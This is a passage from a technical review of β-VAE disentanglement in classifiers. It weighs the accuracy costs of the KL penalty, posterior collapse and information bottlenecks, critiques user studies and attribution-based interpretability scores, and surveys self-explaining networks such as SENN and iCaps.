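None of those experiments included a classification head. Shneider and colleagues added one to a β-VAE, hoping that disentanglement would make the classifier easier to prune, which means deleting weights without losing accuracy. They compared it with a plain convolutional network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR10. Before pruning, the accuracies were as follows, in per cent with standard deviations:

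| Model | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.2 ± 0.2 | 78.1 ± 0.0 |
| β = 1 | 96.3 ± 0.5 | 49.0 ± 1.4 |
| β = 3 | 95.3 ± 1.7 | 51.1 ± 4.5 |
| β = 5 | 96.9 ± 1.0 | 47.2 ± 9.4 |
| β = 10 | 95.7 ± 0.6 | 10.0 ± 0.0 |

On MNIST, the β-VAE classifiers were 1 to 3 points less accurate than the plain network, with no trend in β. On CIFAR10, accuracy was already 29 points lower at β = 1, which is an ordinary VAE. Between β = 1 and β = 5, average accuracy changed by about 2 points in either direction, less than the spread between runs at the two higher settings. Most of the loss therefore came from turning the classifier into a VAE, and the extra penalty made no detectable difference until β = 10.

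Shneider and colleagues attribute the VAE's lower classification accuracy to competition between several training objectives. Their comparison can't isolate the cause, because the VAE has a reconstruction task, random sampling and a KL penalty of weight 1, and the plain network has none of these.

The KL penalty may matter more than its weight suggests. In the published loss function, the KL term and the cross-entropy both have weight 1, so encoding information about the label raises the KL term by at least as much as it lowers the cross-entropy, as in an information bottleneck with β = 1. The classification head therefore depends on whatever the encoder keeps for reconstruction. In MNIST, the strokes that identify a digit are most of what varies between images. In a photograph, the background and lighting change far more pixels than the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. This would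 explain why accuracy fell slightly on MNIST and severely on the photographs, provided the code used the published weights.

The results of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez fit this explanation. With their much larger cross-entropy weights, 6,000 and 12,000, a classifier with a decoder averaged between 71% and 74% accuracy on CIFAR10 over five runs. With the cross-entropy weight at 6,000, raising the joint weight on reconstruction and KL divergence from 0.01 to 0.9 improved the reconstruction term from −1,858 to −1,315 and lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 71.5%. At 12,000, a similar improvement lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. They used a different encoder and had no plain network for comparison, so their results don't show how much the VAE lowered accuracy overall, but they do suggest that a decoder need not halve it.

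Shneider and colleagues call their results inconclusive. The networks were small, with 69,000 parameters for MNIST and 2.9 million for CIFAR10. The averages cover three runs "where available", and the deviation of 0.0 for the plain network on CIFAR10 may mean that there was only one run. They did not measure disentanglement, so it is unclear whether β = 5 separated the factors better than β = 1. They suggest using the dSprites dataset and the MIG metric in a follow-up.

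### Posterior collapse

With ten equally common categories, a classifier that gives the same answer for every image scores exactly 10%. Shneider and colleagues read their last CIFAR10 result as a sign of posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the prior for every input. The KL divergence is then zero, and the latents are pure noise, of no use to the head or the decoder. In the apple example this happens at β = 50, when encoding even position would add more to the KL penalty than it would take off the reconstruction loss. A cross-entropy term of weight 1 can't prevent the collapse, for the reason just given.

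Their interpretation is plausible, but a network whose training had failed numerically could also give the same answer for every image. The KL divergence of the trained model would distinguish the two cases, but they don't report it.

The β at which collapse begins depends on the data and on how a program scales its losses, so a β of 1 is not always a mild setting. In *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025), a study of low-compute approximations to simulations, β-VAEs did not reduce their reconstruction error at all when β was 0.01, 0.1 or 1. At 0.001, the average error fell by about two orders of magnitude.

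### Compression without a decoder

In classifiers trained with the variational information bottleneck, which do not reconstruct images, a mild KL penalty has done little harm to accuracy and has sometimes improved it. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13% with β = 0.001, which is 25 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images. Dropout and two other standard methods against overfitting gave error rates between 1.34% and 1.40% in their runs. *Deep Deterministic Information Bottleneck with Matrix-based Entropy Functional* (2021) reran their code and reproduced most of the improvement, with an error rate of 1.17%.

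For ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, Alemi and colleagues trained classifiers on features from an existing network. Accuracy was 78.75% without a bottleneck and 80.12% with a bottleneck at β = 0.01. At that setting, the model kept about 45 bits of information per image, compared with over 10,000 bits at β = 0. The existing network, which had learned its features without any penalty, was still slightly more accurate, at 80.4%.

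In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli and Bose (2026) trained bottleneck classifiers from scratch on MNIST, CIFAR10 and two other image collections, using eight penalty weights and ten seeds. For comparison, they trained a convolutional encoder without a penalty, froze it, and then added a small compressor and a head for each weight. Averaged over datasets and weights, accuracy was 65.6% with the frozen encoder and 57.3% with training from scratch. The difference came mainly from strong penalties, under which the classifiers trained from scratch collapsed. At weak penalties, training from scratch gave worse cross-entropy and less reliable confidence estimates than the frozen encoder.

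Some of the accuracy loss under a strong penalty is therefore avoidable. The latents could have held more information about the label, but an encoder trained under heavy compression from the start did not learn to extract it. A developer could train an accurate encoder first and penalise only a later layer, although the experiment did not test whether the compressed dimensions would be readable.

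Tavakoli and Bose also describe which information a bottleneck drops first. If inputs and targets are jointly normal, the best encoder has a fixed set of input directions, and the penalty weight changes only how strongly it transmits each one. It drops a direction once the weight exceeds ρ², where ρ is the correlation between that direction and the corresponding part of the target. A direction with ρ = 0.9 is kept up to a weight of 0.81, and one with ρ = 0.3 only up to 0.09. Without a decoder, compression therefore first removes the information that least predicts the label, but adding a decoder tends to make it remove what changes the fewest pixels, which may be the bruise.

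They measure the damage done by a fixed encoder *F* with the sufficiency deficit:

$$\epsilon_F = I(X;Y\,|\,F(X))$$

The quantity ε<sub>F</sub> is the information that the input *X* provides about the label *Y* beyond what *F*(*X*) provides. Any head trained on *F*(*X*) has an expected cross-entropy at least ε<sub>F</sub> nats above the best achievable from *X*. This bound applies directly when *F* comes from a β-VAE trained without labels and then frozen.

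Two other recent studies varied the penalty in classifiers for harder images. *EIB-Net* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, reached 97.17% validation accuracy at β = 0.001 and stayed within half a percentage point of that when β was ten times smaller or larger. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, used a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and exchanges information between them through a mechanism called attention. He put a bottleneck on each of its 36 attention heads and trained it on a hundred ImageNet categories.

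Accuracy ranged from 69.2% without attention to 78.2% for the unmodified network. Allowing about one nat of information for every ten patches raised accuracy 1 to 2 points above the no-attention figure, and allowing one nat per patch raised it roughly 2 more. Even with the penalty set to zero, the version with bottlenecks stayed about a point below the unmodified network, so the added components themselves slightly reduced accuracy. Murphy's classifier could not fall to chance accuracy because each patch also had a direct path to the head that bypassed the bottlenecks. An encoder-based classifier has no such path, since all the information goes through the latents.

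### How to run a fair comparison

To find out what disentanglement costs, a researcher would have to add the parts of the β-VAE classifier one at a time, with the same encoder and the same linear head throughout:

| Version | Loss | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and head | Cross-entropy | Baseline accuracy |
| Add sampling and a KL penalty | α × cross-entropy + KL | Cost of noise and compression |
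| Add a decoder | The same, plus reconstruction | Cost of reconstructing the input |
| Raise β to 2, 4 and 8 | The same, with β × KL | Cost of stronger compression |
| Return to β = 1 and penalise total correlation | The decoder version, plus the penalty | Cost of independence alone |

The weight α should stay the same from the second version on. Otherwise a change in accuracy could come from a change in the balance between the label and the other terms. α also has to be well above 1, or the second version will ignore the image. The values of β that worked best for Alemi and colleagues correspond to an α between 100 and 1,000. Repeating the series at several values of α would show how much the result depends on it.

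The researcher should report accuracy and a disentanglement score for every version, and reconstruction error for versions with a decoder. If the classification head receives the latent means, the disentanglement score should use them too. The KL divergence of each dimension would show whether any had collapsed.

dSprites and 3D Shapes would be sensible datasets to start with because their factors are known. On dSprites, one task could be to predict the figure's position, which changes many pixels, and another to predict its shape, which the simplified model of Burgess and colleagues encoded much later. If the pixel account is right, adding the decoder and raising β should lower accuracy on shape before accuracy on position. A further test on photographs would show whether the accuracy results also hold for them.

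Three runs per setting would not be enough. With a standard deviation of 4.5 points, as at β = 3 on CIFAR10, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 3.7 points. Detecting a true difference of 5 points four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 13 runs per setting, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 80.

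## Tests with people and with automatic scores

DCI and MIG give higher scores to latent dimensions that track a single known factor, on the assumption that people find such dimensions easier to understand. Ross and colleagues tested this assumption with participants and knew of no earlier study that had done so. Most later studies use a second computed score instead of participants.

### Matching a picture with sliders

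In Ross and colleagues' task, a participant sees two images produced by the same decoder. The participant uses sliders, one per latent dimension, to try to make the first image match the second, while a percentage shows how close the two are. A match needs 90% agreement on synthetic data and 75% on handwritten digits. Participants can skip a question after 30 to 45 seconds of active effort. The idea is that people who know what each slider does will finish more often and with less trial and error.

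The synthetic data were dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that Ross and colleagues made by adding a sine wave to a straight line:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3\sin(z_4 t + z_5)$$

The five factors are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 crowd workers used a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a "true-factor" model, whose decoder takes the real factors as input. They answered five questions per model and saw the models in random order.

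| Dataset and model | DCI score | Completion rate | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

Completion rose with the DCI score on both datasets. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they divided the usual 5% significance level by 435 to get a threshold of 0.00011. On both datasets, the p-value for the difference between the autoencoder and the true-factor model is well below this threshold. The difference between the autoencoder and the VAE is not significant at this threshold, with p-values of 0.0009 on dSprites and 0.002 on Sinelines.

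The DCI score was a rougher guide to difficulty. Both VAEs scored 0.40, but workers found the one for dSprites nearly as hard as the autoencoder and the one for Sinelines about as easy as the true factors. Comments from three graduate students, who thought aloud as they worked in a pilot study, suggest that some mixtures of factors are harder to work with than others. One student was confused because two sliders of the dSprites VAE moved the figure diagonally, as in the rotated grids that Hristov found. Another quickly found one slider for slope and one for height in the Sinelines VAE.

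These results show that the task can distinguish a very readable decoder from a very unreadable one. They are weaker evidence about independence penalties, because the true-factor model was given the value of every factor and didn't have to discover any. Three models per dataset are also too few to establish how closely people's performance follows the DCI score in general.

### The β-TCVAE on handwritten digits

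The MNIST experiment comes closer to testing an independence penalty. It compared five models with five continuous latent dimensions each. One was a β-TCVAE with β = 10, and another was the same model with the digit's label as an extra input to its decoder, which gave workers a separate control for choosing the digit. The experiment also included InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that some of its inputs can be recovered from its images. Each model was tested with 15 workers, and each worker used only one model and answered seven questions.

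| Model | Completion rate | Difficulty (1 to 7) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 0.40 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 | 5.7 | not applicable |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 0.73 | 3.4 | 20.8 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. The order of the completion rates supports this, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. For pairs of MNIST models, the appendix gives only ranges of p-values, marked with stars. The published means and standard deviations imply a *t* of about 2.6 for the β-TCVAE against the autoencoder, and a p-value of about 0.015, well above the corrected threshold.

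That threshold is very strict for a study of this size. With 15 workers per model and the observed spread, two completion rates would have to differ by about 0.4 to meet it. The β-TCVAE with digit labels had a completion rate 0.35 higher than the autoencoder's, which misses the threshold (p = 0.0006), though its advantage in error accumulated over time meets it. A more lenient correction would cover only completion rates and the ten pairs among these five models, which gives a threshold of 0.005. The completion rate of the model with digit labels is then significantly higher than the autoencoder's, but that of the plain β-TCVAE still is not.

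The VAE is a better comparison for the β-TCVAE than the autoencoder is, because it differs only in lacking the penalty on total correlation. The autoencoder also lacks random sampling and the KL term. Completion rose from 0.40 with the VAE to 0.62 with the β-TCVAE, with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.05. This is the most direct evidence from participants that an independence penalty makes latent dimensions easier to use, but it is only suggestive.

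The mean accumulated error was slightly higher for the β-TCVAE than for the autoencoder (16.0 against 15.7), but the median was lower (10.5 against 14.5), because a few workers did extremely badly with the β-TCVAE. All the workers in a condition used the same trained model. In the experiments of Locatello and colleagues, the random seed accounted for much of the variation in disentanglement, so a β-TCVAE trained with another seed might have been noticeably easier or harder to use.

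### Exclusions and blurry targets

Ross and colleagues excluded MNIST workers who solved none of the seven questions, partly because some had never noticed the buttons for choosing a digit. This left 105 of the 156 workers. They kept 88% of workers for the labelled β-TCVAE with ten latents, but only 42% for the autoencoder with ten latents.

Excluding workers who solved nothing raises a model's average more when more workers fail, so the exclusions probably made the autoencoders look better than they were. Among the remaining workers, completion with ten latents was 0.35 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the labelled β-TCVAE. Counting every excluded worker as a zero lowers these to about 0.15 and 0.62. This correction isn't possible for the VAE and the β-TCVAE with five latents, because Ross and colleagues give retention rates only for the two extremes and the overall average.

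The blurriness of the β-TCVAE's decoder has the opposite effect. Both the starting image and the target come from the model under test, so targets are easier to match when the decoder can produce only a narrow range of images. The β-TCVAE had the highest reconstruction error, which suggests that its range was the narrowest. As a rough illustration, suppose a match requires each of five sliders to be within the right fifth of its range. A random setting then has a 1 in 3,125 chance of matching, or 1 in 125 if two of the sliders do almost nothing.

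Ross and colleagues accept that this objection may explain part of the effect. They reply that people did better with the β-TCVAE with digit labels than with the plain one, even though the labelled model reconstructs better and so has a larger range to search. The true-factor model for Sinelines has no reconstruction error and was the easiest for that dataset. In the think-aloud sessions, participants also described using what they had learned about the sliders.

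The reply shows that the size of the search space doesn't determine performance on its own. It doesn't settle why workers had a better completion rate with the β-TCVAE than with the VAE, because the β-TCVAE also had the blurrier decoder. The labelled model isn't a clear counterexample either, because its advantage may come entirely from the digit control. To separate the explanations, a simple program could play the game on each decoder, moving one slider at a time in whichever direction raises the percentage. If the program also does much better on the β-TCVAE, at least part of the workers' improvement doesn't require any understanding.

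When the sliders made no sense to them, some participants adjusted one after another while watching the percentage. One said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation at the same time. Completing a question therefore does not prove that a participant understood the latent dimensions.

### The names that participants gave

The think-aloud sessions on MNIST provide some evidence about understanding itself. Ten students each used the autoencoder and both versions of the β-TCVAE, and could type a name next to each slider. Five students used models with five latents, and the other five used models with ten.

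With five latents, the autoencoder's sliders received at most one name each. For the labelled β-TCVAE, four of the five students called the digit control "number", "digit" or "class", and all five gave the same continuous slider a name related to rotation or skew. The plain β-TCVAE was in between, as its sliders received plenty of names, but these often described one digit turning into another. Two students called the same slider "3-5-6" and "3-5-blob", and two others called another one "6-7" and "7-6?".

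Names like these show that people can agree on what a dimension does without being able to name the property it represents. One participant compared the β-TCVAE to a matching game in which "you know what you mean but there's not an agreed upon word for it". If a digit classifier reported a contribution from a dimension named "3-5-6", a reader would have some idea of what the model had responded to, but couldn't tell whether it was the curve of the upper stroke or the gap on the left.

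Of the ten students, eight said that the β-TCVAE was more comprehensible than the autoencoder, and nine said that it was less comprehensible than the version with digit labels. The clearest meaning therefore came from the labels that Ross and colleagues supplied rather than from the penalty. Even the labelled model was harder to understand with more dimensions. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether they understood what many of the dimensions meant, students averaged 3.6 with five dimensions and 2.4 with ten. Several of the ten sliders had so little effect that students named them "ignore" or "nothing".

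### Why guessing one dimension did not work

For comparison, Ross and colleagues gave other crowd workers a simpler task, closer to how researchers usually present latent dimensions. Workers saw one decoded example and had to guess whether one latent dimension was low, medium or high. For help, they could look at either latent traversals or sets of examples with low, medium and high values. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

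None of the differences between models on this task passed the corrected significance threshold. With sets of examples, accuracy on dSprites was 61% for the autoencoder and 75% for the true-factor model. On Sinelines, it was 81% for the autoencoder and 65% for the true-factor model. Workers' agreement that a dimension "makes sense" also hardly varied between models.

In the think-aloud sessions, participants could answer without forming any idea of what the dimension meant. They looked for the set of pictures that most resembled the example, a strategy that one of them called "blind trust" in visual matching. This worked well for the Sinelines autoencoder because its high examples all looked alike, as did its low ones.

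Some true factors are hard to read from still pictures. The lowest and highest rotation values look almost the same, because one is close to zero and the other is close to a full turn, and accuracy on rotation and phase fell towards chance. In Sinelines, changing the frequency of a wave with very small amplitude leaves the curve almost unchanged. These dimensions have a perfect DCI score by construction, but they are a practical example of the problem Marconato and colleagues raised in theory, that a dimension can respond to a single property and still be hard to interpret from its values.

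Workers judged vertical position almost perfectly from traversals but struggled with horizontal position, perhaps because the figure moved in the same direction as the row of images. This is a reason for caution about published traversals, since how readable a dimension looks depends partly on how the images are arranged.

### Scores built from feature attributions

Studies with participants are slow, and the slider task requires a decoder. Some researchers therefore compute an interpretability score from feature attributions, estimates of how much each feature contributes to a predictor's output. Two common attribution methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictor's behaviour around one example, and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

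Dervishaj and colleagues applied both methods to recommender systems that compress each user's history into between 2 and 20 latent dimensions. Their procedure starts with the predictors they had already trained for the DCI score, one per factor. For factor *j*, they use LIME or SHAP to find the average size of each latent dimension's contribution, which gives a list of importances *s*<sub>j</sub>. They then normalise the lists and compare every pair:

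$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathrm{JS}(s_j,\,s_k)$$

Here *K* is the number of factors and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two lists are identical and 1 if they share no latent dimensions. The score is high when the predictors for different factors rely on different dimensions.

Across five models and four datasets, the correlations between DCI disentanglement and these two scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.95. Dervishaj and colleagues take this as evidence that disentanglement is closely related to interpretability. But part of the correlation comes from how the scores are defined. Both kinds of score summarise how the same fitted predictors spread their importance over the latent dimensions, and both are higher when each predictor concentrates on a few dimensions.

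The two scores are equal when there are two factors with equal total importance and both scores use the same table of importances. If we scale the table to sum to 1 and treat it as a joint probability distribution, both scores equal the mutual information between the latent dimension and the factor. The earlier example, with importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for one dimension and 0.2 and 0.8 for the other, comes close to this case. Its DCI score and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its two columns are both 0.40.

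The identity doesn't hold exactly in the real study, because there were more than two factors and the DCI score used the decision trees' own importances, while the other scores used LIME or SHAP. But a high correlation between the DCI score and the others mostly shows that different ways of measuring importance agree. It is not independent evidence that people would understand the dimensions.

Even if we accept the scores, the β-VAE did poorly. The disentanglement scores below are averages over five seeds. The denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild a user's history from a corrupted copy, and the matrix factorisation is a linear method similar to PCA.

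| Dataset | Denoising autoencoder | β-VAE | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CDs | 0.226 | 0.130 | 0.264 |
| MovieLens | 0.178 | 0.131 | 0.157 |
| Yelp | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.299 |
| GoodReads, children's books | 0.131 | 0.105 | 0.122 |

The β-VAE had a lower average than the denoising autoencoder on all four datasets, although the difference on Yelp was negligible. Its LIME score was also lower on all four, and its SHAP score was lower on all except Yelp. Dervishaj and colleagues tuned each model for recommendation quality, so a β-VAE tuned for disentanglement might have scored higher.

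In a separate comparison with earlier work, Dervishaj and colleagues give the β-VAE a different MovieLens score, 0.188, which is slightly above the autoencoder's 0.178. This is probably a copying error, because 0.188 is the β-VAE's score for Yelp in their full results. Both of the β-VAE's MovieLens scores are far below the 0.745 that Nema and colleagues reported for a β-VAE on the same dataset in 2021. Dervishaj and colleagues tried other predictors and asked for the original code, but did not receive it. Small differences in how the two groups built their factors from item tags may explain some of the gap.

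Disentanglement had no consistent relation to recommendation quality. A correlation appeared when the researchers accounted for differences between models, but not when they accounted for differences between datasets. A VAE that groups items by the user's apparent intentions was the most accurate model on every dataset but had the highest disentanglement score on only one. Matrix factorisation had the highest score on two, but it recommended less well than the neural networks on most datasets.

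### Attributing latent dimensions to pixels

The attributions in the recommender study run from factors to latent dimensions. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) runs them from latent dimensions back to the input. This describes the encoder and would work for a classifier without a decoder. The paper computes a saliency map for each latent dimension, showing how much each pixel influences that dimension's value. If disentangled dimensions specialise in different parts of an image, their maps should look less alike as β rises.

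They trained 120 models on each of MNIST and dSprites, half β-VAEs and half β-TCVAEs, with β at 1, 5 or 10. As β increased, the similarity between the maps fell only slightly on MNIST (rank correlation −0.15) and rose on dSprites (0.43). Individual maps were also erratic. For example, one dimension responded to the inside of a square in one image and only to its edges in a similar image.

The dSprites result makes sense because different factors can depend on the same pixels. An encoder can compute both position and size from the edges of a figure, so two well-separated dimensions may have nearly identical maps. Similar maps are therefore not evidence that the dimensions are entangled. They show that highlighting pixels is a poor way to find out what a latent dimension means, though it is a natural choice when a classifier has no decoder.

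Dervishaj and colleagues' measure would give a high score to latents whose factors rely on separate dimensions, even if the saliency maps for those dimensions were identical. Two automatic measures based on feature attribution can therefore disagree completely about the same representation. Without testing people, there is no good way to decide which measure better reflects what they can understand.

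### The missing test with a classifier

Participants in the slider experiments learned what a decoder draws. None of them explained a classifier, and no classification head made decisions from the latents. Even in the model with digit labels, the decoder received the label as an input, and the model did not predict it.

A limited search found no user study from 2025 or 2026 in which people predict or correct a classifier's decisions from its latent dimensions. In the nearest recent studies, participants classified images using generated prototypes (*ProDG*, 2026) or judged explanations and descriptions of images (*Conceptualizing Embeddings*, 2026). The older *DISSECT* (2021) used modified β-VAEs as baselines for explaining a separate classifier, and noted that the usefulness of such models for this purpose was not well understood.

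Recent software makes the automatic scores easier to compute but doesn't fill this gap. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that takes a table of latent values and produces a report with DCI scores, MIG, total correlation and a summary written by a language model. Three researchers who tried it found it useful, but they couldn't trace a reported result back to individual samples, which Alafrange and colleagues have since made possible. One remarked that the reports "take some trust that the tool correctly generated the answers". Alafrange and colleagues treat the responses as design feedback and don't claim to have measured understanding.

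A linear head can compensate exactly for a rotation of the latents, which makes a direct test possible. A researcher would take one trained apple classifier, rotate its latents, and adjust the head's weights so that both versions give every photograph the same label. One group of participants would study the original dimensions and their weights, and another group the rotated ones. Both would then predict the classifier's labels for new photographs, including some that it gets wrong. Any difference in their accuracy would have to come from how readable the dimensions are. Repeating the test on encoders trained with and without an independence penalty, at similar accuracy and with several seeds, would show whether the penalty helps. If individual accuracy varied as much as completion rates did in the slider task, the test would need about 44 participants per group for an 80% chance of detecting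 a difference of 15 percentage points.

Correcting a classifier would be a harder test. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) describes a suitable case, in which a β-VAE with β = 2 learned from coloured digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. One latent dimension had a correlation of 0.72 with the label, and varying it changed the digit's colour but mostly preserved its shape. The paper's method uses the correlation to find that dimension automatically. In a user study, participants would instead inspect the dimensions and choose which one the classifier should ignore. The researcher could then set the chosen dimension's weight to zero and measure accuracy on digits with shuffled colours.

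## Classifiers built to be explained through their latent dimensions

Some classifiers use their latent dimensions as the explanation, showing the user what each dimension represents and how much it contributed to the label. The classifiers in this section learn their dimensions without concept labels, unlike GlanceNets and CoLiDR, which use such labels to fix what each dimension means. These classifiers test the case for independent dimensions better than decoders alone do, because the dimensions a person inspects also affect a decision.

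### Weights that change with the input

A linear head is easy to follow, but it gives each latent dimension the same weight for every input, which limits what it can compute. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the self-explaining neural network (SENN), in which a second network chooses the weights separately for each input. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post about a project by Hussain, Hoenes, Bardarov and a fourth student, presents the design as a generalisation of linear regression. An autoencoder's latent dimensions serve as learned concepts *h*<sub>i</sub>(*x*), the second network outputs their weights θ<sub>i</sub>(*x*), and the score for a class is

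$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

For each input, the user sees the contribution θ<sub>i</sub>*h*<sub>i</sub> of every concept and the training images that activate the concept most strongly. The explanation holds only for that input. For example, colour might have a weight of 2.0 for an apple of a red variety and 0.3 for one of a green variety.

Letting the weights vary creates a loophole, because they could do all the classifying themselves. If every concept had the constant value 1, the score would simply be the sum of the weights, and the concepts would explain nothing. SENN therefore adds a penalty:

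$$\big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\mathsf T} J_h(x)\big\|$$

*J*<sub>h</sub> contains the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. By the product rule, the difference inside the bars equals Σ *h*<sub>i</sub>∇θ<sub>i</sub>, the part of the score's change that comes from changing weights. If the concepts are constant, all of the change comes from the weights, so the penalty is large. The penalty is small when similar apples get similar weights.

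Stable weights are of little use if people can't interpret the concepts. SENN's autoencoder is sparse, so only a few dimensions are active for any input, but one dimension can still combine, say, the thickness and the roundness of a digit. The four students rebuilt SENN from scratch and reached accuracies similar to the published ones on handwritten digits and on COMPAS, a table of criminal-justice records. They consider both datasets too simple to show that SENN can match the best ordinary classifiers. Strengthening the penalty also reduced accuracy much more than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported. The students struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense, and the ones they found were not typical.

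They suspected that part of the problem was how SENN learns and displays its concepts. Their version, DiSENN, replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE and the example images with latent traversals. The one explanation they discuss in detail is for a handwritten 7. One traversal begins with a round blob, which opens at the left to form a 7 and ends as a diagonal stroke. This dimension counted towards "7" and against "5", which seems reasonable, but it overlapped with another dimension in the same explanation. The post gives no accuracy, disentanglement score or user test for DiSENN, so the only evidence of its advantage over SENN is a few pictures.

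In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, Günther, Höhn and Schnuck use two β-VAEs. The first VAE's decoder receives the digit's label as an extra input, so its latents only need to encode style, such as slant. The second VAE's decoder receives these style values, so its latents, which serve as the concepts, only need to encode what the style leaves out. The KL term discourages storing the same information twice, but nothing strictly prevents it.

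This model, VaeSENN, was about as accurate as SENN on handwritten digits and CIFAR10, but the post reports no comparison with a plain classifier. Günther and colleagues argue that VaeSENN is more interpretable than SENN, mainly because its latent space is smoother. They plotted 4,000 concept vectors from each model, and VaeSENN's plots had fewer gaps. They also added noise to the concepts of ten images, and the images VaeSENN decoded from these noisy concepts looked more like digits than SENN's did.

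Even an ordinary VAE should do well on both tests because it trains with noisy latents and a KL term, so the results are weak evidence about independence. Whether the concepts overlap less than SENN's is more relevant, but Günther and colleagues saw no clear advantage there.

*Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, by the same three authors, did measure one property: whether a small change to an image could give it the concepts of a different digit. For each image, they measured the distance from its concepts to the nearest concepts of the same class and of another class. They then repeated the second measurement after altering the image slightly to make that distance as small as possible. In SENN, the altered images were about as close to another class as ordinary images were to their own, while in a new model, VSiamSENN, they stayed much further from other classes.

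VSiamSENN trains on groups of three images, two from the same class and one from another, with a loss that pulls the matching pair together and pushes the third image away. It should therefore do well on this measure whether or not its latent dimensions are independent. The measure was not applied to VaeSENN, so it is unclear whether replacing the autoencoder with a β-VAE makes the concepts more stable.

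### Reserving dimensions for the label

In SENN and its successors, a reader must inspect the weights to learn which dimensions matter. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez instead choose before training which latent dimensions the head receives. On handwritten digits, the head received ten dimensions, *z*₁, and apparently five more, *z*₂, went only to the decoder. A traversal along *z*₂ therefore shows changes that the head does not use, while one along *z*₁ shows changes that may affect the decision.

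Without the split, some directions still have no effect on the score, but they rarely line up with single dimensions. For example, if a linear head has weights of 2.0 on colour and 0.5 on size, raising colour by 1 and lowering size by 4 leaves the score unchanged, but a traversal in that direction changes both properties. With a nonlinear head, the directions that leave the score unchanged may also differ from apple to apple.

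A larger β doesn't create such a split. The KL term treats every latent dimension the same way and doesn't involve the head, so it may make the encoder discard or rearrange information, but it doesn't reserve any dimension for the decoder. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez make this point about their own loss, in which β has a different role. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies both the reconstruction term and the KL term, so raising it doesn't strengthen the KL term relative to reconstruction.

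Even with this split, a traversal can hide a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose the decoder uses one dimension in *z*₁ and another in *z*₂ to set an apple's redness. Raising the one in *z*₂ makes the picture redder without changing the score, which wrongly suggests that the classifier ignores redness. But if the encoder then receives the redder picture, it will raise the value in *z*₁ as well, and the label may change. It is therefore essential to feed the decoded images back into the classifier, as Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez did.

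They drew new values for *z*₂ from normal distributions with standard deviations from 0.1 to 5 and plotted how many images kept their label. Their model was more stable than a semi-supervised VAE, an earlier design in which the label is itself an input to the decoder. The version they later interpreted became less stable at large deviations. They therefore limited the explanations to deviations below 2 and showed only images that had kept their label, which makes the published pictures cleaner than a random selection would be.

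To locate the evidence within an image, they compared an original 3 with altered versions and identified the pixels that most affected the distance between their encodings in *z*₁. These pixels were where the upper and lower strokes meet, whereas ordinary attribution methods highlighted the whole centre of the digit. They judged this from a few examples and didn't test whether the more specific highlighting helped anyone predict the classifier's output.

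They also changed the ten dimensions in *z*₁ one at a time and obtained the digits 0 to 9. This makes it easy to show what a 3 would need to become a 0. But it also suggests that each dimension mostly represents one digit, and a dimension that means "looks like a 0" explains little more than the label does.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the split model reached 90.4% to 90.8%, compared with about 84% for the semi-supervised VAE. As on CIFAR10, there was no plain classifier to compare it with.

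### Keeping label information out of the rest

In *iCaps*, Jung, Lee and colleagues try to close the gap by removing label information from the part of the latent code that the classifier doesn't use. A capsule network encodes each image into concept values and represents each class by a vector whose length gives the probability of that class. A separate encoder produces a residual code for everything else. A generator builds images from the concept values and the residual code.

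During training, the program swaps the residual codes of two images with different labels. The generated image must still get the label that belongs to its concept values, with the same confidence as before the swap. The residual encoder must also recover the same code from the generated image. These conditions can hold only if the concept values contain all the information that matters for the label.

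To test the separation, Jung and colleagues trained a new classifier to predict the label from the residual code alone. On photographs of celebrities, labelled by sex, its accuracy was 50.1% with iCaps, no better than guessing, compared with about 79% for two earlier methods and 51.7% for a third. On house numbers, accuracy was 9.9% with iCaps, again at chance level, and between 16% and 45% with the three earlier methods. This is a proper measurement of leakage, though it shows only what one simple classifier could extract.

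The comparison with ordinary classifiers is less favourable than the paper's claim of "no performance degradation" suggests:

| Accuracy (%) | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, a standard network | 99.2 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| DeepCaps, a capsule network | 99.7 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
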